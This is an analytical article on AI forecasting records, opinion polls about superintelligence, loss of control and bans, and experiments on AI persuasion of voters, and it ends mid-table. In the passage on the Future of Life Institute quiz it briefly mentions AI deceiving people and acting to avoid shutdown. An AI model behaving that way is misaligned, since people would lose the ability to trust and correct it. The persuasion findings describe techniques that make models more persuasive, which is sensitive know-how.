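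The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The median expert on the panel put the chance of AGI by 2039 at 25%, even assuming it arrives this century. Different definitions cannot explain a gap that large, because the AI the project describes is at least as hard to build as the panel's AGI. Much of the gap comes from disagreement over whether AI that does AI research will quickly become good at everything else. The panel also answered months before METR's report and the autumn's proofs, so a new round might give earlier dates.

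A conditional forecast can sound more confident than it is. If someone gives a 60% chance of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay them past 2027, the overall chance is only 42%, which is below even odds without any disagreement about the technology. Rodriguez and Cox report that *AI 2040: Plan A* puts the chance of anything like its proposed slowdown at 5% to 20%, although smaller pauses are also possible.

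The AI Futures Project calls for a pause, and an early date makes that call more urgent. This is a reason to look closely at the forecast's assumptions, but it doesn't show that the forecast is biased, since people who sincerely expect superintelligence next year would naturally want to stop it.

### What the public expects

On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, members of the public expected slower progress than experts did. Asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, succeeding 80% of the time, superforecasters gave a median of 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks that take a human expert 3 hours and 6 minutes at that success rate. If that length doubled every 131 days, the rate METR has measured since 2023 at a 50% success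 rate, it would pass eight hours in about six months, roughly a decade before the public's median date.

The public sometimes gives early dates too. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, an American research group, asked US adults when superintelligence would arrive. Among those who thought it would ever exist, the median answer was five years, or about 2028, the same as Sentinel's new date. Most respondents had probably not thought much about the question before. The word "superintelligence" may bring to mind a chatbot that already seems to know everything, while an eight-hour software task is concrete and sounds difficult.

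*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that 39% of US adults and 91% of the company's responding staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A summary on a Korean forum for AI developers, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, who answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

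More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030. This is partly because programmers at an AI company do the sort of work that AI is best at, and little physical work. Experience with AI also differs. Among people who use it at work, 59% of staff and 26% of other adults said a task takes them a quarter of the usual time or less.

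When Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model, the median American's beliefs implied economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, roughly double the usual US rate. The median employee's beliefs implied 17.1%.

Anthropic sells AI, and it published the survey about a month before it listed its shares. A finding that insiders expect enormous progress helps the share price, and employees who own shares have a personal interest in believing it. Staff who didn't respond may also have been less enthusiastic than those who did. But employees may have seen models that the public hasn't. The survey shows that insiders and outsiders have different expectations, but not which group is right.

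Both groups answered before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but solving a famous problem that people had failed to solve for generations is a comparable achievement, and it makes the employees' answer look more reasonable. A Nobel-level discovery in medicine or chemistry would usually also need laboratory work, which AI can't speed up as easily as a proof.

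### How past forecasts have turned out

It is too early to check forecasts of when AI will surpass people at nearly everything, but many smaller predictions can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and that AI experts had done somewhat better.

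| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem (over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time (most panelists) | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 (most panelists) | 4% | 5.7% |
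| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on the economy and employment by now (most forecasters) | No | No |

Todd made the same mistake. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it scored 94% in September. This was partly because he was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Forecasters who did this were bound to underestimate progress if the new trend continued, but they would have looked wise if it had not. Eighteen months of unusually fast progress is a short record for judging forecasters.

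People who expected human-level AI early have mostly predicted AI's test results well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which half the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research, so their early dates did not lead them to overestimate short-term progress.

AI has advanced more slowly than in *AI 2027*, the boldest detailed forecast, but faster than in nearly all the others. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress in 2025, on the measures they could quantify, was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. METR estimates, however, that AI's speedup of research is now five months ahead of the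 scenario.

Executives and celebrities have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that tracks prominent predictions, lists one success among the five it had settled by September 2026. The success was the prediction that an AI system would win a gold medal at the 2025 mathematics Olympiad. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, which it still has not done. Because the website selects the most prominent predictions, its success rate is lower than a representative sample would give. Todd is more favorable to AI company leaders, and suggests that what they expect in six months usually takes six to 18.

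Anthropic forecast that "powerful AI", roughly a match for Nobel winners in most fields, would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance. If it arrives a year late, Anthropic will have been wrong about the date but much closer than researchers who said 2047.

Recent forecasts have tended to predict that AI would gain difficult abilities later than it did and replace workers sooner than it has. Hinton was right that AI would become very good at reading scans, but hospitals still need radiologists. AI company staff and forecasters who predict early dates therefore deserve more trust than the general public about what AI will be able to do in the next year or two, but the public's caution about how fast AI will change working life has been more accurate.

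Neither group has much of a record of forecasting politics. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, and AI agents. Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that its technical predictions held up, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. A forecaster could get the year of superintelligence right and still be quite wrong about its effect on democracy.

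## What opinion surveys show

Most Americans expect AI to become too advanced to control and want it to develop more slowly. Poll results conflict on whether most of them expect it to surpass human intelligence. Few people have a settled view of superintelligence, so the wording of a question can affect their answers more than it would on a familiar subject such as taxes.

How pollsters find people also matters. In a *probability sample*, they pick people at random from nearly the whole population. In an *opt-in sample*, people volunteer, usually for a small reward, and the pollster gives extra weight to groups with too few volunteers. Opt-in polls cost much less and are often accurate on familiar questions, but weighting can't correct for volunteers who click through without reading.

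### Whether AI will surpass people

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization that studies AI risk among other causes, asked 2,444 US adults recruited through an opt-in website how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people. It estimated that 67% of US adults thought this at least moderately likely. In October 2025 YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 US adults for Yahoo, and 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence".

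A majority agreed in one poll that AI would surpass people, and in another, two and a half years later, that it never would. It is more likely that people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, a habit called *acquiescence*, than that many Americans stopped expecting AI to surpass them while it was improving enormously.

YouGov's tables show the same problem within a single poll. The poll asked people how likely each of five predictions was to come true at some point.

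| Prediction | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 61% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64% | 36% |
| AI will become so advanced that it helps solve problems like cancer and climate change | 60% | 40% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 63% | 37% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 53% | 47% |

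Every prediction got a majority. Since 61% and 63% add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have said both that AI would probably never surpass human intelligence and that it would probably become too advanced to control. The overlap could be as large as 61%, and it would be about 38% if the two answers were unrelated.

These beliefs don't strictly contradict each other. As Wiener argued in 1960, people can lose control of a machine that is less intelligent than they are but much faster. But few respondents probably had that in mind, especially because the predicted cause was how intellectually advanced AI would be. A simpler explanation is that many had no firm opinion and picked "somewhat likely", the most common answer to all five predictions. The published results for these predictions also include no "not sure" answers, although 13% gave that answer to YouGov's question just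 before, about whether AI would be good or bad for humanity.

A pollster could avoid much of this by asking people to choose between two opposite statements. Without such a poll, the share of Americans who expect AI to surpass them could be anywhere from about 40% to about two thirds.

Wording affects people's answers even when the question is about AI they can already try. In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 US citizens from its opt-in panel how AI compares with people. On questions that require complex reasoning, 33% thought AI was better and 28% thought it was worse (YouGov, *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, 2026). Seven weeks earlier, a poll for *The Economist* had asked about "reasoning and thinking" in general, and the answers were much less favorable to AI. Among people aged 45 and over, 47% thought AI was worse than humans and 14% thought it was better. Among younger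 adults, 38% thought it was worse and 21% thought it was better (YouGov, 2026). The word "thinking" may have made the answers less favorable by suggesting consciousness, or something else that people are reluctant to attribute to a machine.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found that Americans still rated AI below people on every task included in both the 2023 and 2026 surveys. But between those years, the share who thought AI drove a car worse than a person fell by seven points, and the share who thought it gave worse medical advice fell by five. Most of those who changed their minds now consider AI about as good as people.

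### Whether people expect to lose control

The best evidence on control comes from a survey of 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026 by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications firm. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI if someone built it. That is close to YouGov's 63%, but Bryson Gillette's question was better because it defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. It also asked what would happen if such AI existed, so people who doubt that it ever will could still answer.

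Many more people want humans to control AI than expect humans to lose that control. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, about eight in ten Americans wanted humans to keep control of AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, got similar results in June 2026 when it surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels. Of those voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, according to the institute's report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

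The wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) makes these results less impressive. People had to agree or disagree that there should be an off switch, with no mention of what it might cost or whether anyone knows how to build one. Another statement combined the claim that "there is a serious risk of losing control" with a call for Congress to address it. Someone who thought the risk was small but wanted Congress to look into it would probably have agreed, and so would someone who was terrified. The 84% agreement therefore doesn't measure how many people expect to lose control.

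Polls about extinction differ even more. In 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov's 2025 question set no time limit, so its 53% could include people thinking of the distant future. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a Politico poll in September 2026 also found that most Americans think AI could destroy humanity, though "could" covers even a very small chance.

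In the same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Rethink Priorities notes that people may say they are concerned because they think something is probable, because it would be terrible, or because they feel anxious. A person can be very concerned about a house fire while thinking one unlikely. Commenting on the Quinnipiac results, the computer scientist Brian O'Neill said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

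### Whether people want superintelligence

The most detailed survey on this subject comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the institute by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The resulting report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), states that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

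That 64% includes the 30% who thought superhuman AI should never be developed, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The rest, about a third of adults, would accept it once it was safe. Two thirds of people thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, and about the same share thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to.

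Bryson Gillette first explained to respondents what superhuman AI meant, which makes their answers more informed but also gives the sponsor a chance to influence them. The explanation mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks, and said that such AI could "outmaneuver human organizations" and might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Such a fast takeoff is a disputed forecast, and many respondents were probably hearing about it for the first time.

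The Future of Life Institute also says that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Among the quarter who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can do, 79% considered possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who already thought AI was dangerous would tend to get those questions right, so the scores partly reflected the opinion they were supposed to explain. People who described themselves as experts were more open than others to unrestricted development.

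A year later, in Bryson Gillette's 2026 survey, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. This doesn't show that opposition nearly doubled from the 30% who said "never" in 2025, because the 2026 question was about companies building it, and someone who wanted to wait for proof of safety could reasonably say they were opposed.

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives respondents are given. The AI Policy Institute asked people to compare a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved such systems safe, with two different alternatives.

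| Choice | Ban | Alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or mandatory safety measures | 21% | 66% | 13% |

A campaigner could truthfully report either that voters back a ban by more than three to one or that they reject one by the same margin. Most of those who chose the ban over no regulation evidently wanted some kind of safeguard more than a ban. The AI Policy Institute also deserves credit for publishing both results, although it too campaigns on the issue. In the AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), an official of the AI Policy Network cites the polling as a reason "we need AI legislation now".

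A ban does well in surveys when pollsters offer no alternative. In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently prohibit superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The question combined the pause with the ban, so respondents could not support only the pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most people asked about the pace of development that month wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

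Polls also show that many people want AI to slow down, but the share varies. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll.

### Whether people connect AI with democracy

None of these surveys included a question about whether democracy would survive AI that surpasses people, but several covered parts of that argument. In the 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, 65% of respondents called the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to build superhuman AI, and 65% said the same about the concentration of power in its creators' hands. These are close to two of the main worries about democracy, the loss of human judgment and rule by a small group. However, Bryson Gillette supplied the list of reasons, and between 61% and 66% of respondents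 accepted each risk on it, so the result doesn't show that they would have thought of democracy themselves.

When people describe AI's risks in their own words, they tend to mention something other than a threat to human dominance. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high. When it asked them why, the most common answer was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. Most of these people were probably thinking of children who don't learn to write, rather than a population losing the skills it needs to govern itself.

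People give the clearest answers about familiar decisions. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, from Rutgers University, reports a July 2026 survey that asked an opt-in sample of 5,154 US adults about using AI in decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on any of these without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% did not want AI used at all. The share who would accept it as an assistant ranged from 26% for parole to 34% for hiring.

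This is good evidence that most people want humans to keep the final say, which Dahl considered essential to democracy. They may want this partly because they don't think AI is good enough yet. In October 2025 researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 2,519 adults from an online panel, and only 22% agreed that generative AI can make the right decisions without human supervision (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). The polls don't distinguish people who object to AI judges because they make mistakes from people who share Estlund's view. The first group might accept AI judges that made fewer mistakes, but the second would not.

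The surveys also don't show that people think humanity should give up on AI altogether. In the Wisconsin survey, 29% agreed that humanity should not have the power to create AI, while 46% disagreed.

### AI compared with politicians

People are more willing to let AI govern when the alternative is politicians. In January 2021, IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving some of their national parliament's seats to an algorithm. Its *European Tech Insights* reported that 51% of Europeans were in favor. Support reached 66% in Spain, but 69% of people in Britain were opposed. The idea was supported by 75% of Chinese respondents and opposed by 60% of Americans.

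The survey predates ChatGPT, and most respondents had probably never used AI that could discuss a law. Many may simply have liked the idea of fewer politicians. Americans might have a similar motive, since only 22% of those in YouGov's October 2025 poll had a favorable opinion of Congress. An answer given out of annoyance with politicians is weak evidence of whether people would accept a government they could never vote out.

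The most alarming American result comes from a survey of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, described in Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025). A repost, Sharyl Attkisson's *41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* (2025), adds that 35% would let AI control the world's largest militaries and 56% would not. The military question described the aim as reducing war casualties, without mentioning what could go wrong. Rasmussen ran the survey with a center at the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. A high number suited the sponsor, since the announcement quotes someone calling the results "an incredibly dangerous trajectory" for liberty.

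Young people's answers to online polls are also worth treating with particular care. In 2022 the Pew Research Center asked opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes. People who answer yes to everything can easily add ten percentage points to support for rule by AI. Even so, careless answers probably don't account for all of Rasmussen's 41%.

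Trust in AI also depends on politics. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers that they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans said so. A Republican president who promoted AI had taken office in between, so some people may have been judging the politicians associated with AI more than the technology. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation.

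People also don't seem to want politicians alone to make decisions about AI. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey most often chose international scientific organizations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, with national regulators close behind. The AP-NORC poll found little confidence in either American party to manage AI.

### Who paid for the surveys

The organizations that ask most directly about superintelligence usually want to restrict it. Universities and commercial pollsters ask more often about jobs, regulation and AI's general effects.

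| Survey | Date | Sample | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March and June–July 2026 | 1,330 and 1,320 US adults, probability | University of Pennsylvania |
| Gallup | 2026 | US adults, probability | Gallup and Bentley University |
| Rutgers | July–August 2026 | 5,154 US adults, opt-in | University researchers |
| Eom and colleagues | October 2025 | 2,519 US adults, online panel | University and foundations |
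| YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 US adults, opt-in | Yahoo |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, opt-in | **Campaigns** for AI regulation |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults, text message and panel | **Campaigns** against superintelligence |
| Mousicos, on Bryson Gillette | September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Communications firm that ran the Future of Life Institute's survey |
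| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 US adults, opt-in | Research group concerned with AI risk |

A poll can be accurate even when an advocacy group sponsors it. The AI Policy Institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results, which suggests that the institute's own panel is sound. But YouGov used the same wording, so the comparison could not reveal any bias in the questions.

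Surveys seem to get similar answers on whether AI will be good or bad overall, regardless of sponsor or sampling method. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 42% of Americans in a spring 2026 probability sample expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, while 17% expected a positive one. In March, an opt-in poll for *The Economist* found that 47% were negative about AI's effects on society and 16% were positive (YouGov, 2026).

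Surveys differ on whether younger or older people are more negative about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. But Gallup found the young especially negative, with 47% of adults under 30 saying that AI does more harm than good. Annenberg and Wisconsin also found more pessimism among the young. Careless answers in the AI Policy Institute's sample may explain part of the difference, or young people may be both more excited about AI and more convinced that it does harm.

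### How much people care

Agreeing with a pollster about AI doesn't show that someone thinks about it at other times. Rethink Priorities tested this in 2023 by asking people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction. An estimated 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. In the same survey, 72% said they worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects, although 51% supported a pause on some AI research.

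Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* describes a more recent survey in which voters ranked AI 29th in importance out of 39 issues. AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year and had overtaken climate change, guns and abortion. This ranking can't be compared with the 4%, because voters can consider an issue important without thinking it threatens extinction.

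The rise in concern about AI may be mainly economic. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 79% of the public worry that the government has no plan for when AI displaces whole industries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* reports that when voters have to choose, they lean toward worrying more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control. A candidate who talked only about superintelligence would therefore miss much of what worries people. But people who lose their jobs to AI also lose bargaining power, so voters who never think about superintelligence may still care about one way it could weaken democracy.

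### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew asked people in 25 countries how they felt about its growing use in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited. In the United States and Italy the figure was 50%, but in South Korea it was 16%.

The 25 countries Pew surveyed did not include China. Ipsos included it in the 2024 *AI Monitor*, an online survey in 32 countries. In China, 83% of respondents agreed that products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States.

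Ipsos warns that its online samples in China and several other countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the population, and such people tend to like new technology. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticize something their government promotes. These problems probably don't explain a gap of 44 points. Rapid economic growth may have given many people in China good reason to associate new technology with a better life. But the Chinese figures don't show that the public there would accept losing control to superintelligence, since a person can like AI products and still fear it.

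### What changed between 2018 and 2026

Discussions of American opinion usually start with a survey of 2,000 adults that YouGov carried out in June 2018 for researchers at Oxford. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that 31% supported developing "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Another 27% opposed it, and the rest were neutral or unsure.

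Opposition has probably grown since 2018, because the gap between that 27% and the 58% who opposed superintelligent AI in 2026 is so large. But the surveys differ, so nobody can say by how much. The 2018 question was about a machine that outperforms the median worker, which is much less alarming than one that outperforms everybody. The 2018 survey also covered all adults, while the 2026 survey covered only registered voters.

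Wording alone can produce large differences between survey results. In early 2023, a Monmouth University poll found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. About three months later, a Rethink Priorities poll found that 48% did. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", while Rethink Priorities offered more choices between the extremes. Public opinion can't have improved that much in three months, so the questions or the samples must explain most of the difference.

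The safest comparisons use the same pollster and the same question.

| Question | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| Some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 |
| Angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19% in late 2024 | 30% in August 2026 |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative (Annenberg) | 42% in spring 2026 | 39% in summer 2026 |
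| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 65% in spring 2026 | 68% in summer 2026 |
| Oppose new data centers nearby (Annenberg) | 49% in spring 2026 | 61% in summer 2026 |

In Gallup's surveys, Americans' opinion of AI improved for two years and then fell back to about its 2023 level. Someone who saw only the last two years of results would think Americans were turning against AI for the first time.

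The two Annenberg surveys are especially useful because 1,241 people answered both. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that only the change in opinion on data centers was larger than chance could easily explain. People became more opposed to data centers, which they could see being built near them, while their general view of AI hardly changed.

The averages also hide changes in individual answers. The correlation between people's answers about AI's effect on the country in the first survey and the second was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their position relative to everyone else. Many people therefore changed their answers, in both directions, within about four months, even though this question is much easier than whether they would accept rule by superintelligence.

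## What experiments show about opinion and persuasion

Many people change their answers about AI within months, but asking them again can't show what changed their minds. Researchers can test whether a message changes people's answers by choosing at random who reads it. Before anyone reads the message, the two groups differ only by chance, so if their answers afterwards differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference.

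Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) used both methods in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*. They first analyzed answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries and found that those who thought AI replaced jobs instead of creating them were less satisfied with democracy. But someone who has just lost a job may blame both AI and the government, in which case neither opinion caused the other. The researchers adjusted for political views and social background, but could not adjust for anything the survey hadn't asked about.

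In a later experiment, 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States read about either a future in which AI replaces workers or one in which it creates jobs. Those who read about job losses reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to get involved in politics about AI. People who already resented the government were about equally common in both groups, so existing resentment can't explain the difference.

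According to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*, the effect was very large. That may be partly because the two groups read about opposite futures. Without a third group that read something neutral, nobody can tell how much the bad news lowered trust and how much the good news raised it. Even so, the result is worrying for the argument about bargaining power. People who expect AI to take their jobs may withdraw from politics when they could achieve the most, while employers and governments still need them.

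### What makes people more afraid of AI

Some critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short summaries about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms (such as bias and misinformation) or its benefits. A control group read nothing.

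The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which gave the critics some support. But this effect fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment.

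This is good evidence that a person can worry about both. It doesn't settle whether legislators and newspapers can, since parliamentary time and front-page space are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, notes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulation are still unknown.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether writers frighten people by describing AI as if it were a person. The study gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of articles about AI in one of two versions. Where one version said that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to almost all the participants' answers, including those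 about whether humans might lose control of AI. For articles about language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive.

Another 97 people read articles about AI's dangers, one of which compared AI to nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a much lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. It is unclear whether they also became more afraid of losing control, because the group was small and Hou and colleagues asked different questions about this before and after the reading. This part of the study also had no comparison group, so some of the changes could have come from answering a survey twice. But the contrast suggests that what an article says about AI matters more than whether it makes AI sound human.

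Campaigners want to know which warnings lead people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for advocacy and communications groups, so they have a professional interest in the answer. In experiments by Granulo and colleagues, reading about job losses made people less willing to get involved, so warnings about jobs may also discourage action.

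Trying AI has a different effect from reading about it. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age adults in Britain use generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk than the others and liked the technology better, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy. People can evidently want more protection from economic change without being more afraid of AI.

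### When people accept AI as a decision-maker

Polls find that most people want a human to have the final say. For *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich assigned 572 people to judge EU decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by both together. People tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They thought politicians alone gave citizens the most chance to take part, but they rated the joint arrangement as highly as politicians alone for its process and results.

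So adding politicians removed most of the objection to AI. This is reassuring if the politicians really decide. But Lazar and Pascal point out that people who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop paying attention. Participants in an experiment like this can't see whether the human is doing anything, so a government could win acceptance for AI decisions by adding an official who approves all of them.

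AI can put people off public discussions even when it only helps citizens talk to one another. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, told some of 1,850 people in Germany that organized public discussions would use AI. These people were less willing than the others to take part and expected the discussions to be worse. The effect was stronger among people who thought AI was risky and weaker among those who thought it benefited society. If the same happened in practice, using AI in a citizens' assembly about AI could discourage many of the people most worried about it from taking part.

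Acceptance of AI also depends on what people think of the humans in charge and of the organization the AI comes from. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* cites a study in which people became more favorable to AI allocating medical resources after they read about racial and economic inequality in medical outcomes. The same article reports that people in more corrupt countries are more supportive of AI in decision-making, though more and less corrupt countries also differ in many other ways. In a study by Kennedy and colleagues, described in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, people trusted an algorithm more if it came from a prestigious university than if it came from a private company, the source of most AI that governments could use today.

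People may also agree to give AI more power than they realize. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* mentions a 2024 study in which more than 60% of participants would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%. If the AI cast its 25% as a single block, it would decide every question on which fewer than two thirds of the politicians agreed.

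### AI against human persuaders

Persuasion is one of the abilities AI would need to override people. Long before AI could do that, its ability to persuade could give whoever controls the best systems more influence over voters.

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive chats moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points and were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. After a month, more than a third of the effect of chats with one model, GPT-4o, remained.

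Using ten times as much computing power to train a model made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small, freely available model as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o by having it choose the most persuasive of several possible replies, so persuasive AI will be hard to confine to a few large companies.

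Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people fear, added less than half a point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, they found no clear advantage for interactive messages.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' support for candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video advertisements tested in earlier campaigns. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. Effects on opposition voters in Canada and Poland were larger,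 at about 10 points, perhaps because Americans had already heard most of the arguments about Trump.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with world champion debaters and professional canvassers, who were offered prizes of up to £1,000. The participants they tried to persuade did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine.

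| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
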